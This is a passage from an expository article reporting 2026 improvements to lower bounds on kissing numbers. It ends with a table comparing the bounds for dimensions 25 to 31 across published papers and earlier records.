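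Yang and colleagues set 17 further records in dimensions 32 and above. In October, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39* (Lin, 2026) improved the bounds in those seven dimensions. In November, Kamenetsky improved the bounds in dimensions 49 to 61 by applying the lifting height of 1/2 to a 48-dimensional lattice.

### The bounds as of December 2026

Finding the current values now means checking both Cohn's table and public repositories. Cohn has added the autumn's results to the table quickly. By 22 October it already listed several bounds from Yang and colleagues for dimensions above 31, according to the comparison in Lin's paper. But some new configurations appear first, or only, in repositories such as Kravatskiy's, which also covers the dimensions between 25 and 31.

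The last column below therefore gives the highest bounds stated in research papers. The values for dimensions 25 and 27 are each one sphere higher than those in the repositories. For dimensions 26 and 28 to 31, a repository may hold a larger configuration, and in dimension 26 the argument above gives at least 198,908.

| Dimension | Kallal, Kan and Wang, 2016 | PackingStar | Latest value in a paper | Source of the latest value |
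|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 197,580 | Yang and colleagues |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 198,552 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 201,567 | Yang and colleagues |
| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 204,522 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 209,497 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 220,442 | Takhanov and Yun |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 238,354 | Takhanov and Yun |
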